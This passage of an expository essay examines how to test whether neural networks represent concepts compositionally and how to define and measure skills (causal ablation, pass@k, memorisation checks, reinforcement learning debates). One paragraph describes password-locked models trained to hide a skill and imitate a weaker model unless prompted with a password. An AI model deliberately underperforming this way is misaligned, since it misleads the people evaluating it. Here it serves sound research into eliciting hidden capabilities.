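The layout probe uses the direction (1, 1, −1, −1), and the last column shows what remains after projecting it out. The average activations are then the same for both layouts, which is the condition LEACE uses to make linear probes fail. A shape probe along (1, −1, 1, −1) still works perfectly, and a classifier that picks the largest of the four numbers still labels every image correctly. Like the real encoders, this network passes the modularity test but fails the causal one.

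However, it would fail `is_token_of_type`. A layout probe trained on ovals would rely on the first and third units, which are both 0 for rectangles. The real encoders did much better than chance on unseen classes, so they must have some code for the parts that is shared across classes. A mixture of shared codes and class codes could produce all four published results.

If a classifier still gets the layout right after the erasure, it must be getting it from the activations, so the failed test does not show that layout plays no part in its decisions. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) adds that ablation can show at most whether a model uses a concept, not how. An interchange intervention would be more informative. If a researcher replaced "horizontal" with "vertical" in the activations for a dax, the classifier should answer with the class of clean vertical ovals.

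Lovering and Pavlick also checked whether the parts might combine into the whole in earlier layers. Probes recognised the parts in earlier layers than the classes, and the error rates for classes were close to what the errors on their parts would predict. But on individual images, the probes and the classifier mostly made different mistakes until the final layer. Lovering and Pavlick consider this inconclusive, because two classifiers that are both guessing would also disagree.

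### Does the verdict depend on Fodor?

Lovering and Pavlick assume Fodor's theory is true and build their test world to match it, so every class is a combination of parts. The combinations are very simple. "Vertical" and "oval" can be combined in only one way, whereas the words in "John loves Mary" can be rearranged into "Mary loves John", which means something different. They therefore regard passing their tests as necessary but not sufficient for meeting Fodor's conditions.

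The causal test is harder to dismiss than the tests of constituency, which someone who rejects Fodor's theory could set aside. Freiesleben deliberately leaves out recombination but still requires that removing the relevant part of the model changes the prediction. He differs in treating concept learning as a matter of degree. For example, a child who can add positive numbers but not negative ones has partly learned addition. On this view, a score of 75% on unseen classes may describe a partly learned concept, and there is little reason to convert it into a pass or a fail.

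Another objection is that a concept may legitimately change with its context. Lovering and Pavlick acknowledge a long debate about this, and *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) points out that even Fodor and Pylyshyn made exceptions for idioms, context-sensitive words and expressions such as "good". What makes a knife good is different from what makes a friend good, so if a probe for "good" works on knives but fails on friends, the network may still represent the concept soundly. Such a failure is much harder to excuse for "vertical". A tester should therefore say beforehand in which contexts the concept ought to stay the same.

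These tests evaluate the tool as well as the encoder, as Lovering and Pavlick stress. The same encoder could fail with one version of `ablate` and pass with another. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains that this is a general problem with ablation because networks spread a concept over many units, each of which also helps to encode other concepts. Projecting out a direction avoids the need to find a single responsible unit, but in the four-unit example it still leaves the layout recoverable.

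### Recombination in language models

Newer work uses better tools on larger models. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, tested whether language models bind words to positions in a reusable way. They call the word a filler and the position a role, and they approximate a model's activations by

$$E = W\Big(\sum_i f_i\otimes r_i\Big)+b$$

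where $f_i$ and $r_i$ are lists of numbers for each filler and its role, and $\otimes$ multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other. For example, let "cats" be (1, 2), "dogs" (3, 1), the subject role (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). If we leave out the verb and the final transformation by $W$ and $b$, "cats chase dogs" becomes (1, 2, 3, 1) and "dogs chase cats" becomes (3, 1, 1, 2). Adding the words without roles would give (4, 3) for both.

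McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to the activations of GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, coding and grammar. When they replaced the model's activations for the input with those computed from the formula, average accuracy fell by at most 2.4 percentage points on any task.

They then edited single constituents. To move "polite" from the object of a sentence to its subject, they subtracted the term for "polite" as an object adjective and added the term for it as a subject adjective. The model should then answer as if it had been given the altered sentence, and for adjectives it did so 98% of the time. Across 31 types of edit, it did so 90.3% of the time on average.

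In 2022, Lovering and Pavlick could not say whether the causal failure was fundamental to neural networks or a limitation of the tools. The edits to GPT-OSS are strong evidence that it is not fundamental, but they don't show that the five image encoders would pass with a better tool. The fillers are also mostly words, numbers and letters from the input. Moving "polite" shows that the model tracks which noun the word modifies, which is less than having a concept of politeness.

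McCoy and colleagues also tested recombination directly, by fitting the formula on data that left out certain pairs, such as the letter C in third position, and then testing it on those pairs. If the network had an unrelated code for each pair, the formula could at best identify the leftover letters and put them in a random order. With $n$ new pairs, it would be right $1/n!$ of the time, or one time in six for three pairs. When there were several new pairs, the formula did much better than this for nearly all the small networks trained on letter sequences. It also did so for the activations that language models compute at the full stop after a list or sentence.

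As with Lovering and Pavlick's unseen classes, these combinations were withheld only from the tool. The networks may have encountered them all in training, so the result concerns how they encode combinations, not whether they can handle new ones. A separately trained decoder also read the full-stop activations, so this part of the evidence does not show that the language models use the code.

### The same concept in different formats

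In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) also changed the context. They gave four language models examples of seven relations, such as antonyms or cause and effect, in three formats: open questions in English, open questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions. A concept of "antonym" should be the same in all three.

Attention heads were selected by two methods. The first corrupted the examples in a prompt, copied in a head's average activations from intact prompts, and measured how much the probability of the right answer rose. The second looked for heads whose outputs were similar whenever two prompts used the same relation, whatever the format. In the largest Llama model, the top 20 heads by each method did not overlap, and the top 100 shared only six. In the heads with the most effect on answers, the vectors encoding the same relation in different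 formats were almost at right angles.

The two sets of heads have different effects when used for steering. One prompt mixed examples of antonyms with French translations and then gave the word "salty". Adding the antonym vector from the causally effective heads raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points when the vector came from open English questions. When it came from multiple-choice questions, it instead raised the probability of an opening bracket by 53 points. The vector from the format-independent heads raised the probability of "sweet" in both cases, by 49 points when it came from open questions and 35 when it came from multiple-choice questions.

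The split resembles the one in the image encoders, where the classifier seemed not to use the codes that generalised. Steering with the format-independent heads works, but they had little effect on prompts that contained no examples of the relation. Opiełka and colleagues don't know whether these heads normally pass information to the others or only act as a backup. Their method looked for heads that each encode all seven relations, so it may have missed a head that specialises in antonyms.

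These findings are compatible with those for GPT-OSS. McCoy and colleagues fitted a separate formula for each task, and the roles that worked best were specific to the task. A constituent can therefore be reusable within one task but coded differently in another. This is closer to Carruthers's partial recombination than to Evans's constraint.

Even if a model's representations were fully reusable, the model might not reuse them. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) recounts the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa's argument that a machine can build its representations from reusable symbols such as "John", "loves" and "Mary" without being able to form every combination of them. Behaviour must therefore be tested separately, and the behavioural evidence is mixed. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) gives the example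 of a language model that can write a Shakespearean poem proving that there are infinitely many primes, a combination unlikely to have appeared in its training data.

By contrast, *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?* (2026) trained models of up to 4 billion parameters on family relations and other facts about 512 renamed people. From "Dana's parent is Ines", a model should be able to derive that Ines's child is Dana. The models often failed at such derivations, especially when the training sentences named every person along a chain of relations. However, these models are small by current standards, and a model may fail to draw a conclusion that it can represent.

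## What it means for a network to have a skill

A network may not make use of everything it represents, so a claim about what it can do needs a criterion of its own. A skill is a capacity to succeed across a class of tasks, including instances not seen in training. Many papers call this a capability or an ability. (In work on AI agents, "skill" can also mean a package of instructions that an agent loads when needed, as in *SkVM* (2026). Loading one leaves the network's weights unchanged.)

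### Successes, scores and learning

A single success is weak evidence that a network has a skill. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, imagine a program called UNIFORM that ignores its input and picks each piece of text at random. UNIFORM has some chance of producing any answer a language model gives, yet it can do almost nothing. They conclude that ability requires reliable success across a range of questions. The degree of reliability required depends on the skill, since even rare success at something harmful may be a concern.

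A benchmark score covers many questions, but it also reflects how testers ask and mark them. In *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement*, Li, Yuan and Xu (2026) attribute the score to the model, the questions, the prompt format, the method for choosing words from the model's probabilities, the marking rule and some noise. In one experiment, further training cut a model's score on the reasoning benchmark BBH by 46.8%, to 25.1. The model often gave the right answer but then kept writing, because a fault in the training setup had removed the signal for ending a text. After the fault was repaired, training on the same data produced a score of 66.4, higher than the original. Because retraining produced a different network, the right answers in the faulty network's output are better evidence of its skill than the new score.

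Skill also differs from the ability to learn new skills. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019), a task includes a rule for generating situations and a function that scores responses. A learning system produces a "skill program", which then responds to new situations on its own. A trained network with fixed weights is a skill program, and its training procedure is part of the learning system. Skill is therefore relative to a task, and calling a network skilled also requires choosing a minimum score.

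If one training procedure needs 4,000 biographies to recognise occupations with 80% accuracy and another needs 400,000, the two resulting networks are equally skilled at this task, but the first procedure acquires the skill more efficiently. Chollet equates intelligence with this efficiency, taking into account what the system knew at the start and how hard the new situations are. Developers can raise a system's skill at one task by adding data or built-in knowledge, so a high score on that task is weak evidence that the system could learn another.

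### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky introduced the distinction between competence and performance in 1965. Competence usually means the knowledge behind a capacity, and performance the behaviour that exercises it. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Language Model Evaluation*, Millière and Rathkopf (2024) trace this formulation to Chaz Firestone and offer another that doesn't attribute knowledge to a network. They define performance as how closely a system's behaviour meets a standard of success, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions.

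Test performance can be a poor guide to competence, since a student can do well by cheating or badly because of anxiety. Millière and Rathkopf think researchers guard against mistaking a language model's good performance for competence but neglect the opposite error of taking poor performance as evidence that competence is missing. In one study they discuss, people outperformed language models on sentences with nested clauses, but only the people had received instructions and practice. When Andrew Lampinen put a few examples into the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better.

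It isn't always clear what counts as an outside obstacle. Language models do well at analogies between strings of letters, but do worse when researchers scramble the alphabet. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell took this as evidence against a general capacity for analogy. Taylor Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which the models do badly without a tool. Millière and Rathkopf suggest that a failure is due to an outside obstacle if it comes from parts of the system other than those that explain its successes. This criterion is reasonable, but applying it requires knowing how the network solves the ordinary version. An easier check would be to number the letters in the prompt and see whether performance recovers.

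### The conditional account

According to Harding and Sharadin, most researchers implicitly hold that a model can do something if it does it reliably under some background conditions. "Model" here means only the architecture and weights, so the prompt and the method of choosing output words count as background conditions. But success under such conditions can be a coincidence. If a model is told to answer 57 to every question and is then asked for 23 + 34, its correct answer is no evidence that it can add.

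They therefore add a condition. A model is able to do a task if, under some set of background conditions, the following holds reliably across queries: if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task, the model succeeds. They call this "trying", without claiming that the model has intentions. For a practical test, they propose that an output counts as an attempt if it meets two requirements:

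- **Sensitivity:** the output changes when the query changes in a way relevant to the task, for instance from 23 + 34 to 24 + 34.
- **Insensitivity:** the output stays the same when only irrelevant details change, for instance from "+" to "plus".

The tester discards outputs that are not attempts and measures success on the rest. A model that answers 57 to every question fails the sensitivity requirement, so the tester discards its answers even when 57 is correct.

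The sensitivity requirement needs refining, because changing 23 + 34 to 24 + 33 is relevant to addition but shouldn't change the answer. This change also helps tell addition from multiplication, since the sum stays at 57 while the product rises from 782 to 792. A tester should predict whether each change will alter the output. Harding and Sharadin present their test as only one way to apply the definition, and accept that some cases will require looking inside the model.

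### Definitions based on data and on stability

In *Skill-it!*, Chen, Roberts and colleagues (2023) define a skill $s$ as a unit of behaviour with an associated set of texts $\mathcal X_s$, such that training a model on some of them, $\mathcal D_s\subset\mathcal X_s$, improves its average performance on the others, $\mathcal X_s\setminus\mathcal D_s$. They measure performance by loss, which is lower when the model assigns more probability to the actual next words. A model has learned the skill once its average loss on the remaining texts falls to a chosen value.

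This definition is so permissive that a random sample of English text would qualify, because training on half of it would usually reduce the loss on the other half. Chen and colleagues therefore look for sets of skills in which learning one makes some, but not all, of the others easier to learn. They draw a link from one skill to another if mixing in the first skill's data does not increase the total data needed to learn the second. Grouping one dataset by type of instruction produced 97.4% of the possible links, so the groups were hardly distinct. Grouping legal texts by source produced 3.9%. Grouping a third dataset by task category produced 42.7%, which suggests a more useful division.

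In one experiment, a model was trained to write questions in Spanish. Replacing three quarters of the training data with data from related tasks, such as writing questions in English, gave a 4.1% lower loss than training on Spanish questions alone. Training experiments can therefore show that a proposed division into skills is wrong. But a model with lower loss can still fail at the task, because the probability of the right answer could rise from 0.001 to 0.1 while a wrong answer remains more likely.

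Balasubramanian, Lin and colleagues (2026), whose "Master Key Hypothesis" concerns the transfer of capabilities between models, use a definition based on stability. For queries $q$ from a distribution $Q$, prompts $p$ from a distribution $\mathcal P$ and a performance measure $m$, a capability is present in model $\mathcal M$ if

$$\mathbb E_{q\sim Q,\;p\sim\mathcal P}\big[m(\mathcal M;q,p)\big]\ge\tau$$

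and performance stays significantly above the baseline $\tau$ under small changes of wording. The second condition matters because a model that always succeeds with half of the prompts and never with the other half would still average 50%. They call a capability latent if prompting or steering can bring it out, and absent if the model needs training to acquire it.

### Four test cases

The definitions disagree about four kinds of network that testers often have to judge:

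| Account | Memorised the answers | Succeeds once in 1,000 attempts | Succeeds only with an unusual prompt | Would succeed after ten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millière and Rathkopf | Not competent | Competent only if an obstacle causes the failures | Competent if the prompt removes an obstacle | Competent if the examples only clarify the task |
| Harding and Sharadin | Not able, though their behavioural test can miss this | Able if the other 999 outputs are not attempts | Able, if the prompt doesn't supply the answers | Able if the examples are in the prompt |
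| Chen and colleagues | Not learned | Depends on the chosen loss | Not learned, if the loss is high on ordinary text | Not yet learned |
| Balasubramanian and colleagues | Present, if the test uses only memorised questions | Depends on the baseline | Latent | Latent if the examples are in the prompt, otherwise absent |

Suppose a language model has memorised the sums for 1,000 of the 8,100 pairs of two-digit numbers. It gives the correct sum for these pairs in any wording and a random number for all others. If the test uses only the memorised pairs, the model's performance is high and stable under rewording, so it meets the stability-based definition. The data-based definition avoids this problem because it is based on performance on texts outside the training set.

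This model should also fail the conditional account, but it passes the behavioural test. For a stored pair, changing a number changes the output and rewording does not, so the output counts as an attempt. For any other pair, rewording produces a new random number, so the tester discards the output. The model gets all the remaining queries right because they contain only stored pairs. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model "tries" on only a narrow range of queries, so a tester should report that only 12% of the queries counted as attempts. Requiring the right answer after each change would fix the problem, but then a model could never try and fail.

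A model that had stored all 8,100 sums of two two-digit numbers would be harder to judge. Harding and Sharadin would probably say it can add two-digit numbers, since they think someone who had memorised every Ming vase could detect forgeries. Millière and Rathkopf deny that a lookup table is competence, because it can't deal with new cases. This model would meet no new cases in two-digit addition, so their reason applies only to larger numbers. Anyone who claims that the model can add therefore has to state the range of numbers they mean.

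One success in a thousand attempts is evidence of a skill only if guessing would succeed less often. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so a random guess is right once in a thousand attempts on average. Li and colleagues gave a model 128 attempts at each problem from 2025, and it solved 6.67% of them at least once. Random guessing would be expected to solve $1-0.999^{128}$, or about 12%. Random text would practically never produce a long working program, so one success in a thousand at that task would be good evidence of a partial skill.

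Under the conditional account, whether a model has an ability also depends on the other 999 outputs. If they are refusals, the model may succeed whenever it tries, but if they are wrong answers, it lacks the ability. A new prompt might therefore help a model that refuses, while a model that answers wrongly probably needs more training, even if both have the same success rate. Harding and Sharadin use this distinction to explain why training on human preferences makes harmful outputs rarer without removing the underlying ability.

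Suppose model A answers 80% of questions correctly with a standard prompt and 82% with its best prompt, while model B gets 60% and 90%. Harding and Sharadin would compare the models' best scores, so B would rank higher. The evaluation suite HELM uses the same prompts for every model because its developers regard prompts as part of users' behaviour, and by that standard A would rank higher. An average over ordinary prompts is more useful to a company whose customers will type plain questions, but a tester who wants to know whether anyone could get dangerous instructions out of a model needs the result from the most effective prompt.

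Harding and Sharadin count a model as able to do a task if it succeeds when given ten examples in the prompt, because they treat the prompt as a background condition. Using the same examples to adjust the weights produces, in their view, a new model, whose success is only indirect evidence about the old one's abilities. They argue that adjusting an existing model differs from training a new one only in degree.

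A model can also learn from examples in its prompt. Ten sums are too few to teach addition, so if a model adds correctly after reading them, it could probably add already. But ten examples of an invented rule, such as labelling biographies "blue" if they mention a pet, may be enough to teach the rule. Success then shows that the model can learn from examples, which is closer to what Chollet calls skill-acquisition efficiency than to a skill it already had. How much the examples reveal about the task seems more important than whether the model sees them in its prompt or during training.

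### Can a claim of competence be refuted?

If a model has a skill whenever there are conditions under which it would succeed, no failure seems to show that it lacks the skill, because a better prompt might always turn up. Harding and Sharadin's procedure doesn't fully solve this problem, because the tester tries several sets of conditions, but a model lacks the skill only if no set would work.

A claim that a network has a skill can be refuted if it names the test conditions in advance. For example, the claim might be that a model adds two-digit numbers with 90% accuracy under at least one of 50 listed prompts, with one attempt per question and no change to its weights. Scoring below 90% under all 50 prompts would refute it. Saying that the model would succeed with some other prompt is a new claim, which needs its own test. It is legitimate to blame a failure on something other than a lack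 of skill if that explanation makes a testable prediction. If a model fails only because it keeps writing after the right answer, cutting off the extra text should raise its score.

This reply makes the claim less general, since "can add" becomes "can add under these conditions", but that is often acceptable. Harding and Sharadin themselves distinguish a general ability from an ability in a particular deployment. A model behind a perfect content filter, for example, may keep a general ability but be unable to exercise it in that deployment.

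A model that never attempts a task raises a different problem, because "whenever it tries, it succeeds" is then trivially true. Harding and Sharadin admit that if a model were trained so well that no prompt could make it try to produce hate speech, it would seem to have lost the ability, but under their definition it might still count as having it. They suggest the definition could be amended to require that the model have some practically available action that would lead to success if tried. Requiring a minimum number of attempts would also help in a test.

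Listing many conditions can also make a claim too easy to confirm. Suppose a model guesses on 20 questions with four options each. With one prompt, it has a 1.4% chance of getting at least half right. The chance that at least one of 50 prompts reaches that score is about 50% if the guesses are independent. A tester who picks the best prompt therefore has to score it again on new questions.

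## Testing whether a network has a skill

A network that has memorised the answers may pass a skill test without having the skill, and a network that has the skill may fail because of how the tester posed the task. Naming the test conditions in advance makes a claim refutable, but it doesn't prevent either error.

### Memorised answers

The most direct check for memorisation is to search the training text for the test questions, usually by looking for long runs of words that appear in both. This misses paraphrases and translations, and outsiders can't do it if a company keeps its training data secret. Using new material avoids both problems. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) uses some test sentences from March 2023 news articles, which were very unlikely to be in the models' training data. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (Hu,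 Potetz and colleagues, 2026) uses more than 33,000 new questions written by people, although its images and videos come from public datasets.

Another option is to keep a published problem and change its numbers. Suppose a model solves 90% of the published problems but only 70% of the renumbered ones. If both sets are equally hard and the model always gets memorised problems right, the memorised share $m$ satisfies

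$$m + (1-m)\times 0.7 = 0.9$$

so $m$ is about 0.67. The model memorised two thirds of the published problems, but its score rose by only 20 points because it could have solved most of them anyway. GSM-Symbolic (2024) turned 100 school maths problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each. The models it tested generally did worse when only the numbers changed. New numbers can also make the arithmetic harder, so a fair comparison keeps them about the same size.

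Testers can also use problems longer than those in training. In *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained six language models on one-operation problems from four unusual algebraic systems, then tested them on problems with two to five operations. One system imitates a cipher machine with three rotors. Combining the settings A, C, Z and B, B, C gives B, D, B, because the letters in each position are added as numbers, with A as 0, and the count returns to A after Z. Accuracy fell with length roughly as $p^N$, where $p$ is the accuracy on one operation and $N$ is the number of operations.

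A drop in accuracy on longer problems is weak evidence against a skill. A model that gets each step right 95% of the time should solve 77% of five-step problems and 36% of twenty-step ones, even if it combines the steps without trouble. Only a score well below the product of the single-step accuracies suggests a separate problem with length.

Skill-Mix (2023) tests whether a model can combine skills in new ways. It picks several skills, such as using a metaphor or a red herring, at random from a list of 101 and asks the model to use all of them in a short text on one of 100 topics. With five skills, there are about 7.9 billion combinations of skills and topic. The paper argues that the training text can't cover this many, so a model that succeeds on random combinations can't just be copying. It treats GPT-4's reasonable performance with five skills as evidence that the model was doing more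 than copying.

The argument depends on the number of skills. Suppose the training text contains 10 billion short passages, each skill occurs independently in 1% of them, and each topic in 0.1%. A particular pair of skills then occurs with a particular topic in about 1,000 passages, so the model could have memorised an example. For five particular skills and one topic, the expected number is 0.001. Real skills are not independent, since an author who uses one rhetorical device often uses others, so the true number is probably higher. The argument also rules out only copying whole texts, so a model could still adapt a familiar passage that shows three of the skills and add a stock sentence for each of the other two.

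### Skills that a prompt fails to show

Hu and Levy compared two ways of testing whether a language model follows the rules of English. The direct way is to give the model "The keys to the cabinet" and check whether it assigns a higher probability to "are" than to "is" as the next word. The other is to ask the model in a prompt which word is most likely to come next. This second test also depends on whether the model can answer questions about language, so a model could fail it despite assigning the right probabilities.

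Hu and Levy tested three versions of Flan-T5 and three of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. For grammar, they used 735 sentence pairs such as "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied". Across all their tasks, directly comparing the models' probabilities almost always gave the best results. Prompts that showed both sentences worked better than prompts that asked about one sentence at a time, at least for the models that did better than guessing. They conclude that failing a prompt test doesn't prove that a model lacks a grammatical rule.

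This seems right, though the gap may be a different size in newer models, and the prompts contained no worked examples. Direct comparison can also overstate a model's skill. In one of the plausibility tests, a model should give "arrow" a higher probability than "interview" after "The archer released the". A model could pass just by associating archers with arrows, even if it hasn't learned what can be released.

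*Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2024) added probes to the comparison. On syntax, probes on the last layer scored 97% and prompts scored 56.1%, where guessing gives 50%. The paper suggests that probes could serve as the ground truth for what a model knows about language. But a probe's success doesn't show that the model can use the information. The paper's control replaces each sentence's activations with random numbers. A probe can't use those to predict anything about a new sentence, so the control does little to measure what the probe could learn from the words themselves. An untrained network would be a harder baseline.

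Training the models to follow instructions improved their answers to prompts about grammar but hardly changed the probes' scores. One would expect this if the models already had the information but had trouble with the questions.

A model can also fail a task with several steps because it makes a mistake in an early one. Hu and colleagues divided ten image or video tasks into 46 smaller ones and tested 12 models with and without the correct answers to the earlier steps. On tasks that required reasoning, these answers raised average accuracy from 41% to 72%. On spatial and temporal tasks, 72–75% of the errors remained, so these are more likely due to a lack of the skill itself than to earlier mistakes.

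However, supplying *wrong* answers to the earlier steps also improved the reasoning scores of 10 of the 12 models. The hints probably help partly by showing how to break the problem down, so mistakes on the earlier steps can't explain the whole rise from 41% to 72%.

### Repeated attempts

Sampling many answers to the same question can reveal skills that a model shows only occasionally. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

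$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

A model that succeeds 1% of the time has a 92% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. To estimate pass@k, testers usually make $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and work out how often $k$ of the attempts, chosen at random, would include a correct one:

$$1-\binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

For example, if 2 of 10 attempts are correct, 56 of the 252 possible sets of five contain no correct attempt, so pass@5 is 78%.

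Repeated attempts also raise the score from guessing. Someone who guesses among four options has a 94% chance of at least one right answer in ten attempts. Testers therefore need to compare a pass@k score with the score that k guesses would achieve. Programming tasks largely avoid this problem. In mathematics, testers can read the reasoning and count only the attempts that reach the answer validly.

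Average pass@k also depends on how success is spread over the problems, so which of two models scores higher can change with $k$. Suppose model A solves each problem on 10% of attempts, while model B always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, B leads 60% to 10%. With nine attempts, A overtakes B, because $1-0.9^9$ is about 61%, and with 256 attempts A solves practically every problem.

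### Training as a form of elicitation

If prompts and repeated attempts fail, a tester can train the network briefly on examples of the task, but this may teach the skill it is supposed to reveal. Suppose a language model answers 20% of a set of chemistry questions correctly, and 85% after training on 50 other chemistry questions. It may have already known the chemistry and learned only how to answer, or it may have learned the chemistry from the examples.

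Using fewer examples makes it less likely that training taught the model the skill, but doesn't rule it out. A better control is to train on another subject in the same format. If training on 50 history questions also raises the chemistry score to 80%, that training can't have taught the model chemistry. The result is harder to interpret if the score doesn't rise, because something specific to chemistry questions may still be preventing the model from using what it knows.

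The strongest control applies the same training to a network known to lack the skill, such as a model trained on the same text with the chemistry removed. If 50 examples raise its score from 20% to only 30%, they are unlikely to explain the first model's rise to 85%. If they raise it to 80%, the first model probably learned the skill from them. A network with random weights would be a poor control because it lacks English as well as chemistry, so it would learn little from the examples in any case.

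Researchers can also test elicitation methods on networks that have a skill but don't show it by default. In 2024, researchers trained "password-locked" language models to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a weaker model otherwise. Because they knew how well each model performed with the password, they could measure how much of that performance a method recovered without it. A few good demonstrations often recovered most of it, sometimes even on tasks that the demonstrations didn't cover. Poor demonstrations recovered it less reliably.

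Such experiments help testers interpret failures. Suppose a method recovers the skill in nine out of ten locked networks and never produces it in a network that lacks it. If a tester gives a new network a 50% chance of having the skill, a failed attempt lowers that to about 9%. But this assumes that the skill is as easy to recover in the new network as in the locked ones. Researchers added the lock with a short round of extra training, which more training may easily undo. A skill that a network fails to show for other reasons could be harder to bring out.

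### Does reinforcement learning create skills?

The same difficulty is behind a dispute about reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a method companies use to train models to reason. A language model attempts problems, a program checks the answers, and training makes correct attempts more likely. This clearly raises accuracy, but researchers disagree about whether the model acquires new skills or becomes more reliable at using those it already had.

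Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue for greater reliability. They compared models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original (base) models caught up and usually overtook them as the number of attempts grew. In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on another 821 from the same collection:

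| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Training more than quadrupled the model's first-attempt accuracy (pass@1) on the training problems, but the model solved slightly fewer of them than before when given 256 attempts at each. After step 150, pass@1 rose by another 16 points on the training problems but only 3 points on new ones, which means much of the later gain didn't carry over to new problems.

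Lists of the problems each model solved show the same pattern. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, the base model solved 23. The trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the base model missed.

Guessing is a serious concern on the AIME. Yue and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 attempts at each problem, and that many random guesses would include the right answer 64% of the time. They therefore removed 12 problems that the base model could sometimes answer without any reasoning, and read the solutions to the hardest of the rest. The base model had answered seven of these correctly, with a valid solution for at least five, and the trained model had answered six correctly, with a valid solution for four. These numbers are small, but the base models also did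 better at large $k$ on programming problems, where guessing hardly matters.

A model of similar design serves as a positive control. It was trained by distillation, meaning it learned from a stronger model's written solutions, and it scored well above its base model at every $k$. Pass@k can therefore detect a gain in skill, which makes the lack of a gain after reinforcement learning more informative.

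Another of their arguments is weaker. They found that the trained model's solutions to two AIME problems were quite probable under the base model, and they conclude that reinforcement learning adds no new reasoning. The review *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a general version of this argument, in which reinforcement learning can't expand what a model can do because it never introduces words outside the base model's distribution. But a language model normally gives every possible text some probability, so by that standard no training of any kind could create a skill. Whether training added a skill depends on how small the probability was before training.

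#### The overtraining reply

In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) accept that pass@256 often falls but dispute what this shows. Training typically makes eight attempts at each problem. If one of the eight succeeds, the success rate is probably around 1/8, which makes pass@256 practically 100%. More training on that problem can't raise its pass@256, but it can make the model's answers less varied and so make the model less likely to solve other problems. Pass@256 across all problems could then fall even while the model was learning to solve new ones.

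Some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable during training, but even more changed from solvable to unsolvable. Some changes in both directions will occur by chance. A model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row, and may well succeed in the next 256 without having learned anything. Researchers therefore need to compare the number of newly solved problems with the number in a second run of the unchanged base model.

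Their experiment on the cause is more persuasive. When they trained only on problems the model had failed in all eight attempts, pass@256 rose above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Training on problems the model already solved more often tended to lower it. They developed a method that concentrates on problems with few successes, which raised pass@256 on the 2025 AIME from 16 to 19 of the 30 problems (53.3% to 63.3%). On two larger benchmarks, pass@256 was almost unchanged, at about 78% and 81%. So reinforcement learning doesn't have to narrow the range of problems a model can solve. The evidence that it widens that range is weaker, and all of it comes from one training set and models of about 7 billion parameters.

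The comparison also depends heavily on $k$, the number of attempts. On the benchmark MATH-500, a model trained with a standard reinforcement learning method did better than the base model with up to four attempts and worse with eight or more. On the 2025 AIME, it did better with up to eight and worse from 16 on. Some of the gain at small $k$ comes from formatting rather than reasoning skill. The usual scoring requires the final answer to be in a box at a particular place. When Chen and colleagues accepted a correct boxed answer anywhere in the response, the base model's scores rose on every benchmark. They interpret part of the benefit of short training as learning to present answers properly.

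Researchers can interpret the same kind of result in opposite ways. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-parameter model through 13 checkpoints of reinforcement learning. Its pass@1 on school maths problems rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and its pass@256 from 94.5% to 96.9%. They say the high pass@256 proves the model already had the knowledge. But by Yue and colleagues' standard, the rise in pass@256 would count as a small expansion. The rise is only three problems out of 128, too few to support either interpretation.

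Bangera and Gupta also trained probes to detect arithmetic errors they had planted in the model's reasoning, and the probes did about equally well at every checkpoint. This suggests that training didn't change how the model represents such errors. But their first checkpoint came after 200 steps of reinforcement learning, so they would have missed any earlier change. A model could also learn to solve new problems without getting better at representing errors.

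#### How the threshold decides

Wang and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning creates skills by making existing ones more reliable. Suppose a problem has five steps and a model gets each of them right 30% of the time. It solves the whole problem with probability $0.3^5$, or 0.24%. If training raises the accuracy on each step to 70%, the probability becomes $0.7^5$, or 16.8%. The model now sometimes solves a problem it almost never solved before, without having learned any new kind of step.

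In the experiment, a model counted as incapable of a problem if it failed all 128 attempts, and as capable if it succeeded in at least 12.5% of them. After training on single operations only, the models became capable of 22.6% of the longer problems they had been incapable of before. Their average success rate on these newly solvable problems was about 60%. Since the training included only single operations, the models can't have memorised the longer solutions during it.

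Whether this is a new skill depends on where one draws the line. The same change from 0.24% to 16.8% can support every possible verdict:

| Criterion for having the skill | Before training | After training | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
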